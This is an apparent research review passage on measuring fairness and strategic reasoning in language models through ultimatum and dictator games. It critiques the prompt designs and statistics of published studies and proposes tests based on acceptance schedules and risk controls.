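Polachek and colleagues have made the most detailed published comparison of the two games in language models. They based it on a 2011 ultimatum experiment in which Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested whether people still care about fairness when the sums are very large. Andersen's team worked in villages in Northeast India, where low wages made large stakes affordable. The 916 participants divided sums ranging from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local pay. Average offers fell from 24% at the lowest stake to 12% at the highest, although only 24 proposers had 20,000 rupees to divide. The experiment had no dictator game, so it provides no human gap between ultimatum and dictator offers to compare with the models' gaps.

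Polachek and colleagues kept Andersen's instructions but added a dictator version and a fifth stake of 200,000 rupees. They also told each model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, the average that some of Andersen's participants had earned beforehand. They queried each model 150 times for each of the 20 combinations of game, stake and wealth, or 3,000 times in total.

The table gives each model's average over the five stakes, weighted equally, and its lowest and highest gap at any single stake.

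| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap in points | Lowest and highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 18.8% | 3.3% | +15.5 | +6.4, +26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.4% | 22.4% | +15.0 | +10.4, +23.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.3% | 34.1% | +11.2 | +1.4, +29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.9% | 15.1% | +9.8 | −5.9, +19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 | +2.2, +6.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36.7% | 41.0% | −4.3 | −15.0, +20.0 |
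| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.5% | 6.8% | −5.3 | −13.1, +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 46.2% | −11.5 | −18.7, −5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 22.5% | 48.8% | −26.3 | −32.3, −17.6 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.1% | 34.6% | −29.5 | −46.5, −11.9 |

Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues call these five strategically sophisticated and conclude that the others fail to distinguish a game with retaliation from one without it.

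Two of the paper's model names don't match the identifiers in its appendix, so either the names or the identifiers must be wrong. The identifier for "GPT-5.1" is for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the one for "Opus 4.1" is for the November 2025 version of Opus 4.5.

The gaps are also less certain than 3,000 answers per model would suggest. For GPT-5.1, the standard error of the average gap is about 0.5 points if every answer counts as independent. If the five stakes count as five observations, it is about 5.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +26. Under this more cautious method, three of the ten models have clearly positive gaps (Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), three have clearly negative ones (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5), and the other four have gaps that could be zero. This check is still rough, because every stake used the same text, and new wordings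 might move the gaps further.

Repeated answers can add little information, as Sonnet 4.5 shows. As a dictator, it gave exactly half in all 300 answers at each of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, and exactly 20% in all 300 answers at 2,000 rupees. At 20,000 rupees its average was 35%, and the reported standard error matches an equal mix of 20% and 50% answers, perhaps one answer for each wealth level. The gap between its ultimatum and dictator offers is +20 points at 2,000 rupees and −15 at 200,000, so it is hard to say that the model has a characteristic gap.

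At 2,000 rupees, Polachek and colleagues could use only 181 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 300 dictator answers and 188 of its 300 ultimatum answers. If the unusable answers came more often from one kind of decision, they would distort the gap between the model's dictator and ultimatum offers.

### Instructions that argue for a low offer

Andersen's team wrote their instructions to produce enough low offers to measure how often responders rejected them. They explained that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

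This is a sensible way to study human responders, but it makes it harder to test a model's fairness as a proposer. A model that offers one rupee may have calculated that one rupee is best, or it may be following the advice. Human offers in Andersen's experiment averaged 19%, about half the usual figure for ultimatum offers, so the wording probably affected people too. The high stakes and the different population could also have lowered the average.

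The dictator prompt includes the advice that a proposer should offer the minimum to leave with as much money as possible. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in almost every dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. Polachek and colleagues see it as a close copy of *homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economic theory. But a model that does whatever the prompt recommends would give the same answers.

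DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning gives some support to the strategic interpretation. In the two examples that Polachek and colleagues print, the model had 20 rupees to divide. It weighed the money it would keep against the risk that the responder would feel insulted and reject the offer, and it offered five rupees both times. But it also named the ultimatum game, noted that people in experiments offer about 30 to 40%, and wrote that the instructions were pushing it towards one rupee. Part of its positive gap may therefore come from recognizing the game and applying published results about human responders.

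DeepSeek-R1's gap is small, but the size of the gap alone is weak evidence of how strategic an agent is. A perfectly selfish player will offer one rupee in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game if they believe that everyone accepts one rupee. The gap is then five percentage points when they have 20 rupees to divide, and practically zero when they have 200,000. Because the gap depends heavily on what the proposer expects the responder to accept, the tester has to measure that expectation separately.

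The smallest coin also explains an apparent sensitivity to stakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose ultimatum offers fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 5.9% to zero. Polachek and colleagues suggest that it can take the value of the stakes into account, but a model that always offers one rupee would show much the same pattern, because one rupee is 5% of 20 rupees and 0.05% of 2,000. Gemini's average offers at these two stakes were about one and six rupees.

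Results for Anthropic's models suggest that the advice in the Andersen instructions might matter a lot. Affonso's prompts stated the rules and asked for a choice, and the models offered 40 to 50% in ultimatum games. Under the Andersen instructions, the model labelled Opus 4.1 offered 19% and gave 3% as a dictator. If its identifier is correct, this model is actually Opus 4.5, which often cooperated in the final round of Affonso's repeated games. Perhaps the advice made it less generous, or perhaps a habit of cooperating doesn't carry over to dividing money. Rerunning the dictator game without the advice would do much to show which explanation is right.

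### Did five models miss the veto?

The models with clearly negative gaps responded strongly to the difference between the two prompts, but in the opposite direction to the one theory predicts. If they had not responded to the responder's power to refuse, their gaps would have been close to zero. With 200 rupees to divide, Kimi K1.5 gave an average of 47% as a dictator and offered exactly one rupee every time in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 gave almost half as a dictator and less than a quarter in the ultimatum game.

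The prediction holds whether the proposer is greedy, inequality-averse or generous. Let V(s) be the value to the proposer of giving the other player a share s, with rejection worth zero, and let p(s) be the probability that the responder accepts. A dictator chooses the share s* that maximizes V(s), while an ultimatum proposer chooses the share that maximizes p(s) × V(s). An offer below s* has a V(s) no higher than V(s*), and it is no more likely to be accepted, provided that responders are never less willing to accept more money. The proposer therefore can't do better by offering less than s*, as long as they value that division at least as much as a rejection.

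If the gap is reliably negative, the model therefore can't have both a fixed preference over the two players' money and a sensible belief about responders. A negative gap is evidence that some other difference between the prompts is affecting the model.

The most obvious possible cause is the advice in the prompts. The dictator prompt recommends a minimal gift in two sentences. The ultimatum prompt contains a longer argument that reasons from what the responder should do to what the proposer should offer. A model that follows a reasoned argument more readily than a recommendation without reasons would offer less in the ultimatum game, even if it understood that the responder could reject the offer.

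Polachek and colleagues' prompt variations show that small changes in wording can move offers this far. All their prompts begin by telling the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version of the ultimatum prompt, they repeated this instruction just before the request for a number. The repetition raised Kimi's offers by an estimated 30 points, about the size of its negative gap. It raised GPT-4's by 15 points and GPT-4o's by five, which would still leave both gaps negative. They didn't repeat the instruction in the dictator prompt, so the second version can't provide another fair estimate of the gap. But if repeating one sentence can move a model's offers by 30 points, a 30-point gap between two differently worded prompts is weak evidence about the veto's effect.

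The sentence about existing wealth also had a surprising effect, with nine of the ten models making lower ultimatum offers when told they already had 493 rupees. The difference was about 15 points for GPT-4 and Kimi. Andersen's team found no significant effect of wealth in people. A proposer that disliked being ahead and counted its existing money would have offered more.

Another, more charitable explanation is that a dictator is solely responsible for what the other player receives, while an ultimatum proposer may feel that the responder can look after themselves. A model could have learned this attitude from human writing. If so, the argument above would fail, because the model would value the same division of money differently in each game. The published data can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of the advice.

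A comprehension question would show whether a model has missed that the responder can reject the offer. A harder test is to state in the prompt that nearly all earlier responders refused one rupee. A model that still offers one rupee either doesn't understand that it will probably lose its share or doesn't care about keeping it.

### Gaps near zero and offers above half

A gap near zero means different things at different levels of giving. If an agent gives half in both games, it may dislike being ahead (β above 0.5), follow an equal-split norm, or ignore the veto. If it gives almost nothing in both, it may be selfish and expect the responder to accept anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro at 20 rupees had a gap of 0.4 points, with averages of 5.9% and 5.5%. GPT-5.1 at 200,000 rupees had a gap of 1.4 points, with both averages close to half. Testers should therefore report both averages along with the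 gap.

High dictator gifts also leave little room for a positive gap. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4% as a dictator when the prompt assigned it no persona. Unless the model offers more than half in the ultimatum game, its gap can't exceed 3.6 percentage points, even if it takes the risk of rejection into account.

In that paper, the researchers looked for a common source of the model's behaviour in the two games. They recorded its internal activity under prompts that described it as "generous", which led it to give 49.1%, or "selfish", which led it to give 22.1%. They built a steering vector from the difference in activity, a pattern they could add to the model's activity while it produced an answer. Adding the pattern raised gifts in the dictator game and offers in the ultimatum game, and subtracting it lowered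 both. The same pattern barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just pushing all numbers up.

This pattern fits a preference for equal division better than concern for what the other player gets. The same addition also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as a responder, whereas a generous responder should be willing to accept less. The experiment covers one small model and doesn't show how a larger model might combine such a preference with calculations about whether an offer will be rejected.

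Some ultimatum offers exceed half, such as the 92% that Llama-3.3-70B offered when it played for itself. Araujo and Uhlig call such offers "hyper-fair" and conclude from the models' written explanations that these seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

A dictator game would test that conclusion without relying on what the models write. If Llama-3.3-70B offers 92% to avoid rejection, it should give much less once the other player can't refuse. If it places no value on having the money, it may still give most of it away. Araujo and Uhlig's experiment includes only the ultimatum game, so it can't distinguish a very cautious proposer from an indifferent one.

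### Newer models and agents trained on the game

Polachek and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and they collected the last answers in January 2026. Nobody appears to have published an offer gap for a model released in 2026. Affonso came close by testing models including Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on a set of games that includes both the ultimatum and the dictator game, but the paper doesn't report the dictator gifts.

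Affonso's dataset is public, so another researcher could calculate the gaps from it, with some caution. Most of the games, apparently including these two, ran for ten rounds against the same partner, so a generous ultimatum offer could also be an attempt to earn more in later rounds. The first-round offers would be the closest to a one-shot comparison, but there would be very few of them because the leading models played each fixed opponent only once per game.

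Agents trained from scratch on a known reward would make a cleaner test. Several groups have trained agents on the ultimatum game (e.g. *Decoding fairness*, 2024) with Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn most. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes other such studies and reports that fair offers can emerge from the agents' own learning, without outside pressure, especially when agents value past experience and future rewards.

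If the reward is only the agent's own money, fairness learned in this way should be strategic. Moving the trained agents into a dictator game would test this, but none of these studies appears to have done so. The agents would have to keep learning in the new game, because their first few gifts could be habit. An agent rewarded only with money should then learn that small gifts carry no penalty, and its giving should fall towards zero.

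*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) is a suitable comparison because its agents learn from two objectives, their own payoff and fairness. If fairness is weighted heavily enough in the reward, these agents should keep giving when they play as dictators. But the reward alone may not predict how much they give, because responders' strategies in the ultimatum game did not move steadily in one direction as the pressure for fairness increased.

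## Measuring what the agent expects its partner to accept

An agent that offers half of the money in an ultimatum game is acting strategically only if it expects lower offers to fail too often to be worth making. The offer gap depends on this expectation, but a tester can't infer the expectation from the gap alone. The tester also needs the agent's acceptance schedule, which is the probability the agent assigns to the responder accepting each possible offer.

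Without the schedule, an offer made to avoid rejection is easy to mistake for generosity. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's average ultimatum offer to estimate β, the weight on dislike of being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. But this method would also give a positive β to a selfish agent that expects responders to refuse low offers.

### Asking for the schedule

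The tester lists possible offers, such as every multiple of 10% from zero to 60%, and asks about each one: "Out of 100 people in the responder's position, how many would accept this offer?" The sum, the rules and the description of the responder should match the game prompt word for word. Asking for a number avoids having to interpret phrases such as "quite likely". *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) had to convert such phrases into weights when models named several moves an opponent might make.

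Agents with very different expectations about acceptance can give the same answer when asked only for the lowest offer that the responder would probably accept. An agent that is certain responders accept 30% and refuse anything less will answer 30%, and offering 30% maximizes its expected payoff. An agent that expects half of responders to accept 30%, 70% to accept 40%, and 95% to accept an even split will also answer 30%, but its expected payoff is highest if it offers half.

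The tester should ask about beliefs in a separate conversation from the game. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, cite experiments in which asking people for their beliefs changed how they then played, and they use separate contexts to avoid this problem with language models. If a deployed agent keeps its memory, the tester can ask for the schedule first in half of the trials and for the offer first in the other half. If the offers differ with the order, the tester should rely on those made before the question about beliefs.

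The tester should repeat the questions in several wordings and check that the acceptance probability doesn't fall as the offer rises towards half. If it falls, the agent has probably misunderstood the game.

The last step is to work out the expected share for each offer (the share kept multiplied by the chance of acceptance) and find the highest. The forgone payoff is this highest expected share minus the expected share for the agent's actual offer. It measures how much the agent gives up by being fair, by its own estimates. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* similarly works out the payoff of every available action and checks whether the model chose one of the best. The size of the loss is more informative than this yes-or-no answer because many offers are nearly as good as the best one.

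An agent can also be strategic while being wrong about which offers people will accept. To check whether its expectations are accurate, a tester needs human data on every offer, including those that proposers rarely make. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports survey data from more than 2,000 people on whether they would accept or reject each possible split of $5.

### Two agents that both offer half

Suppose two agents both offer 50% and are certain that the responder will accept. One of them is pessimistic about lower offers and gives an offer of 40% a 0.6 chance of acceptance. Offering 40% would earn it 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the pie on average, less than the 0.50 it gets from an even split. If it thinks offers below 40% are much less likely to be accepted, the even split is its most profitable choice.

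The optimistic agent gives the 40% offer a 0.95 chance of acceptance. That offer would earn it 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 of the pie on average, so by offering half it gives up 7% of the pie, or $7 out of $100. Assuming it acts on the schedule it stated, it isn't maximising its average payoff.

The pessimistic agent's offer doesn't tell us whether it is selfish, because an agent with β = 0.6 and the same beliefs would also offer half. The optimistic agent's offer requires a β of at least 0.37 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but an agent that follows a norm strongly enough (γ of about 7.4 or more) would make the same offer. Giving up 7% for an even split therefore doesn't prove that the agent cares about the responder's share.

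Errors in the stated belief can change the result. Offering 40% has a higher expected payoff than an even split only if the chance of acceptance is above 83%, since 0.83 × 0.6 is about 0.50. If the optimistic agent says 95% but acts as if the chance were 80%, its even split is strategic.

### When caution looks like fairness

If the optimistic agent offers 40%, it has a 5% chance of ending up with nothing. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average payoff to avoid that risk, even if it doesn't care about the responder.

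Economists often model risk aversion with the utility x^r, where x is the player's own money. With r = 1, the player cares only about the average payoff, and a smaller r means more caution. With r = 0.2, the 40% offer is worth 0.95 × 0.6^0.2, or about 0.858, while the even split is worth 0.5^0.2, or about 0.871. The agent therefore prefers the even split for purely selfish reasons, as it would for any r below about 0.28.

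An agent with r = 0.2 is so cautious that it would rather have $4 for certain than a 50% chance of $100. That would be odd in a person, but a tester can't assume that a language model has ordinary attitudes to risk.

The best control is to offer the agent the same gamble with nobody else involved, a choice between $50 for certain and a 95% chance of $60. If it takes the gamble here but offers half in the ultimatum game, aversion to losing money doesn't explain its offer. If it takes the certain $50, its even split isn't evidence of fairness. The control isn't perfect, since an agent might dislike being refused by a person more than losing a bet.

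A tester can also reduce the risk itself by having the agent set one offer for 1,000 different responders. The agent's total earnings will then almost certainly be close to their expected value, so even a cautious agent has little to gain from offering an even split.

### Setting the belief instead of asking for it

In a stronger design, the tester tells the agent how the responder will behave. The responder could be a program that accepts every offer, or the prompt could give the acceptance rate for each offer. The tester then knows what a selfish agent should do without relying on the tested agent's stated beliefs.

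The table shows what five players would offer, in steps of 10%. Under the lenient schedule, 80% of responders accept an offer of 10%, 95% accept 20%, and everyone accepts 30% or more. The moderate schedule, used earlier to compare dictator and ultimatum offers, has acceptance rates of 20, 50, 75, 95 and 100% for offers of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. Under the strict schedule, nobody accepts less than 40%, half accept 40%, and everyone accepts 50%. Nobody accepts zero under any of these three schedules.

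| Player | Responder accepts everything | Lenient | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Mild dislike of being ahead (β = 0.3) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Stronger dislike (β = 0.4) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Very strong dislike (β = 0.6) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Norm-follower (γ = 2.5) | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

All five players offer half under the strict schedule, so we can't infer motive from an even split when the agent expects demanding responders. Telling the agent that the responder accepts every offer separates the players much better and essentially turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game. But the player with β = 0.3 matches the selfish player in every column.

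To tell those two apart, the tester can allow only two offers, 40% and 50%, and make it gradually safer to offer 40%. The prompt says that everyone accepts half and that a proportion p accepts 40%. A selfish player switches to 40% once p is above 83%, while the player with β = 0.3 waits until p is above about 93%. If the agent is indifferent to risk and follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the value of p at which it switches gives

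β = 3 − 2.5/p

A player with β of 0.5 or more never switches. This version can therefore detect a weight on the other player's share too small to produce a gift in an ordinary dictator game. Running the solitary gamble ($50 for certain or $60 with probability p) at the same values of p shows how much of the delay in switching is due to risk aversion.

The closest published example with language models uses a different game, the public goods game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Each of four players had 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared pot, which paid every player 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Teo told the model the others' average contribution, using eleven values from zero to 20, and recorded the model's own contribution 20 times for each value.

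A selfish player contributes nothing, no matter what the others do, since each token contributed returns only 0.4. But the models contributed more when Teo told them the others had. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model added 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on the temperature. The 7-billion-parameter model added 0.25 to 0.34, and the 32-billion-parameter model added 0.47 to 0.70, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who match others' contributions.

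Small models therefore made little use of what the prompt told them about the other players. Such a model might ignore the information that a responder accepts everything and keep offering half, and the tester would mistake it for a fair agent. The tester can check for this by adding a schedule in which responders accept only offers of 60% or more. An agent that uses the information should raise its offer, unless it dislikes getting less than the responder so much that it prefers both players to get nothing.

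Telling the agent that the responder accepts every offer can also change more than its belief about what will be accepted. The agent may take the statement as a hint that the tester wants a low offer, or it may become more protective of someone who can't say no. Giving the acceptance rates in a plain table, with no comment on what they mean for the proposer, reduces the risk that the agent will infer such a hint.

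### Forgone payoffs in published data

Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much their models gave up as proposers, but they assumed what responders would accept instead of asking the models. They set a single threshold for each situation and assumed that an offer succeeds only if it is at or above that threshold. A proposer therefore earns the most by offering exactly the threshold and keeping the rest. The forgone payoff is the percentage of this maximum that the proposer doesn't get.

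The threshold for human responders was 25% of the money. For AI responders, it was the average minimum that the same model had set when it played as the responder. This assumes that a model's own answer is the best estimate of how it would respond.

The table gives their estimates for the four models that have one for every combination of roles.

| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a human | As adviser, against an AI | As adviser, against a human |
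|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 60% | 96% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 97% | 50% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 65% | 45% | 58% |

Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models clearly do not try to maximise their expected payoff. The losses are large, but they combine two opposite mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B loses 96% when it plays for itself because it gives nearly everything away. GPT-5-mini loses 92% as an adviser against a human because it offers almost nothing (about 1.5% at a $10 stake), and under the 25% threshold every such offer counts as a certain rejection.

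The measure is also very unstable when the threshold is tiny. As a responder, GPT-5-mini has an average minimum acceptable offer of only 0.2% of the money. If an AI with a threshold that low accepts a tiny offer, the proposer loses almost nothing. GPT-5-mini's 96% loss as an adviser against an AI therefore means that nearly all of its offers fell just below the threshold. Raising those offers by a few cents could have eliminated almost all of the loss.

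Human responders don't have a single threshold either. Araujo and Uhlig's measure treats 25% as the best offer to a person, so a proposer who offers half gives up a third of the maximum by keeping 50% instead of 75%. With the moderate schedule from the earlier table, the even split gives up only 12% of the best average payoff. If the chance of acceptance for a 25% offer is midway between those for 20% and 30%, that offer would earn the proposer about 47% of the pie on average, less than the even split.

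It is also unclear whether a model's own minimum shows what it expects others to accept. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites a human study in which people who made higher offers also reported higher rejection thresholds. This could mean that people expect others to be like themselves, or equally that people who like equal splits both offer and demand them, whatever they expect others to accept.

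Studies of people face the same problem. A team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies in the late 1990s and found average offers ranging from 26% to 58% of the stake. In most of the societies, people offered more than the income-maximising amount, which the team estimated from the rejections in each society. But the proposers played once and had not seen the rejection rates, so a generous offer may have been a sensible precaution against rejection. Among the Aché of Paraguay, nobody rejected any of 51 offers, which averaged about half the stake, so the data give little evidence of how people there would have responded to a low offer.

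### Generous offers explained by fear of rejection

In the explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected from models, the stated reason for fairness was often that it made acceptance more likely. Some explanations described a generous split as the safest choice because the responder's preferences were unknown.

In one example, Mistral-7B advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, to maximise the chance of getting something. Offering $9 earns at most $1, so it beats an even split on average only if the responder has a less than 20% chance of accepting $5. As a responder, Mistral's minimum acceptable share averaged 47%, so it would usually have accepted $5 itself. Even an agent with r = 0.2 would prefer offering $9 only if it believed the chance of $5 being accepted was below about 72%.

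The explanation is therefore hard to reconcile with a sensible acceptance schedule, although nobody asked the model for one. Mistral may expect AI responders to be far more demanding than it is, it may not care about the money, or it may have written a plausible reason for an offer it made for another reason. Araujo and Uhlig warn that the explanations can't show that a model worked out its offer by coherent optimisation.

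### Do stated beliefs guide choices?

Even a carefully elicited schedule is useful only if the agent acts on it, and people often don't act on their stated beliefs. In an experiment that Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker published in 2008, people played 14 games, each with three options, and stated how likely their opponent was to choose each option. They chose the best response to their stated beliefs only about half the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. They seemed to think more about their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. People forgo payoffs in games where fairness isn't the issue, so a forgone payoff is weak evidence of fairness even in humans.

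Yamin and colleagues tested the link between beliefs and choices in language models without assuming particular preferences. They described patients to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the patient or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the condition, adding the model's decision shouldn't improve a prediction of who has the condition that already uses that probability.

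In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision contained information that the stated probability left out. The amount was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for Llama. The decisions also moved consistently with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly broke this pattern in only one.

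A tester can adapt the second check to the ultimatum game by describing different responders, such as a stranger in a hurry or someone who has just refused three offers. A strategic agent should usually offer less to a responder it says is much more likely to accept low offers. If the agent's stated expectations change a lot between responders but its offers don't, it may be committed to a fair split, or those expectations may not affect its offers. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing their tests doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting.

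Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained probes, simple statistical models that take this activity as input, to estimate hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy. In four of five tasks, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked, so a model may have better information about its opponent than its stated belief reflects.

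The models also made poor use of this information. In 1,000 repeated games with two options per round, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own decoded belief in about 95% of games. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. The models did not fully use their stated beliefs either. Part of the problem was a bias towards whichever option was labelled "A".

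These games didn't involve fairness, and the models were told to maximise their points. An agent that offers half when its schedule implies that 40% would maximise its expected payoff may therefore be failing to act on its beliefs, rather than giving up payoff to be fair. Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't reliably improve their payoffs. This is a problem for the design in which the experimenter sets the agent's beliefs, since an agent may respond to the acceptance rates it is given without working out the best offer.

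The 95% figure probably overstates the problem for current agents that can reason before acting. The prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, so the models couldn't write out a calculation. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in games with two options but reopened with three, and an ultimatum game with offers in steps of 10% has 11.

To check for poor calculation, the tester can also extend the solitary gamble to all 11 options, so that the agent chooses how much money to give up for a better chance of keeping the rest, with the same probabilities as in the ultimatum game. An agent that calculates badly should make similar mistakes in both versions. If the agent chooses the best option when alone but offers a responder more than that, poor calculation is unlikely to explain the higher offer.

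Researchers can also infer beliefs without asking for them. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) did this with 20 models in the trust game, where one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Each model saw the decisions of earlier pairs and predicted what would happen next, and its predictions became the evidence it saw in the next round. After enough rounds, its answers settled on what it expects by default. These inferred expectations were better than human data at predicting how much the models returned. The same procedure could produce an acceptance schedule for the ultimatum game. However, the models' own decisions to return money are only indirect evidence that they act on their expectations about others.

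A more direct check is to show the agent its own schedule before it makes an offer. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) used this approach in simulations of the trust game, adding either the model's own stated beliefs or altered ones to the prompt. If an agent in the ultimatum game lowers its offer from 50% to 40% after seeing its schedule, it probably offered half at first because it failed to use what it already believed, or had not thought about acceptance until the prompt mentioned it, rather than out of fairness.

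## Testing whether the agent rejects unfair offers at a cost

A responder's decision is easier to interpret than a proposer's offer, because the responder doesn't have to predict what the other player will do. In a one-shot game, a responder who refuses a positive offer loses money and has no later rounds to earn it back, so payoff maximisation can't explain the refusal.

Rejecting an unfair offer doesn't show that the responder cares about fairness to others, because the responder is the one being treated unfairly. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player with α = 1 and β = 0 minds being behind but not being ahead. This player rejects an offer of $30 out of $100, but keeps the whole $100 as a dictator. It cares about the other player's share only when it is behind, and then it wants that share to be smaller.

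An agent's refusal of more than half the money would be harder to dismiss as resentment than its refusal of a low offer. In experiments in Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers above half. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the economics textbook CORE Econ, suggests that they disliked inequality even in their own favour, or wanted to avoid the social debt of a large gift. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't produce these refusals, because with β below 1 any share above half is better than nothing. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) adds that responders may find an extremely generous offer manipulative or insincere. A tester should still include offers of 60 to 90%, since most prompts for responders don't show how the agent treats such offers.

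### The lowest offer an inequity-averse responder accepts

Let the total be 1 and the offer be s, which is less than one half. If the responder accepts, it has s and the proposer has 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Its utility is

s − α(1 − 2s)

If it rejects, both players have nothing. There is no inequality to dislike, and its utility is zero. The responder therefore accepts when s − α(1 − 2s) is above zero. Moving the terms with s to one side gives s(1 + 2α) > α, or

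s > α/(1 + 2α)

With α = 1, the threshold is one third, so the responder accepts $34 out of $100 and rejects $33. β does not affect the threshold because the responder never receives more than the proposer.

A tester can also work backwards from the minimum acceptable offer m to the dislike of being behind:

α = m/(1 − 2m)

A minimum acceptable offer of 10% gives α = 0.125, and a minimum of 25% gives 0.5. The formula becomes very sensitive near 50%, where a minimum of 45% gives 4.5 and 48% gives 12. Averages can also be misleading. If half of a model's answers are 0% and the other half are 50%, the average is 25%, which would correspond to a mild dislike of being behind even though none of the individual answers does.

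The calculation assumes that the responder gives its own money a weight of 1. If the weight is λ instead, the threshold becomes α/(λ + 2α). An agent with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 therefore has the same threshold of one third as a person with α = 1 and λ = 1. If λ is zero, any dislike of being behind makes the agent reject every offer below half, and it gives up nothing it values by refusing. As with dictators, the tester should first check that the agent prefers more money to less, by offering it a choice between $20 and nothing with no other player involved.

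### Stating a minimum or answering an offer

Testers can ask the agent for the smallest offer it would accept, or show it an offer and ask for a decision. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* takes the first approach, asking for a whole-dollar amount below which the model will reject the offer. Wang and colleagues also ask for a minimum, but their standard prompt includes an example in which the responder accepts $40 out of $100, which could easily influence the model's answer.

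Asking the agent for the lowest offer it would accept covers every possible offer with one answer, but assumes that the agent would accept anything above that minimum. The answer may also be strategic. If the agent thinks the proposer will see its minimum before making an offer, it may state a high one to get more money. The prompt should therefore state that the proposer will never see the number.

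An agent that rejects an offer already made to it gives up a known amount. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes an offer from a pot of 100 tokens "which have real monetary value" and asks the model to accept or reject it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers every whole-number offer below half the pot, for several pot sizes and in several equivalent wordings.

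*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* uses such answers to find a threshold called the switching point, the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. This threshold is coarse because the pots contained only 2 to 10 units and offers had to be whole numbers. A model that refuses 2 out of 10 and accepts 3 could have any α from about 0.33 to 0.75.

Using both methods shows whether the agent's stated minimum matches its decisions. If an agent states a minimum of 30% but accepts an offer of 10%, it was probably bargaining or reporting what seems fair. Its decision on the actual offer is better evidence of what it will give up.

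The verb in the question also matters. Araujo and Uhlig asked for the lowest share "that you would accept" when the model played for itself, and "that I should accept" when it advised a human. With "would", the model has to predict its own behaviour, while with "should" it has to give advice, which it could take to mean recommending the most profitable choice or the most dignified one. The wording always changed along with the owner of the money, so it's impossible to tell from their data which of the two changed the answers. A tester could separate the two effects by also asking the model, in separate prompts, what it should accept for itself and what it would accept on the user's behalf.

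### What six models demanded

The averages in the table come directly from Araujo and Uhlig. The other columns are calculated from their regression estimates, averaged over the four stakes from $10 to $10,000. "For itself" and "for a human" describe the responder. The proposer is either another AI or a human.

| Model | Average minimum | For itself, AI proposer | For itself, human proposer | For a human, AI proposer | For a human, human proposer |
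|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 28% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12% | 18% | 8% | 6% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16% | – | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36% | 8% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 47% | 48% | 48% | 42% | 46% |

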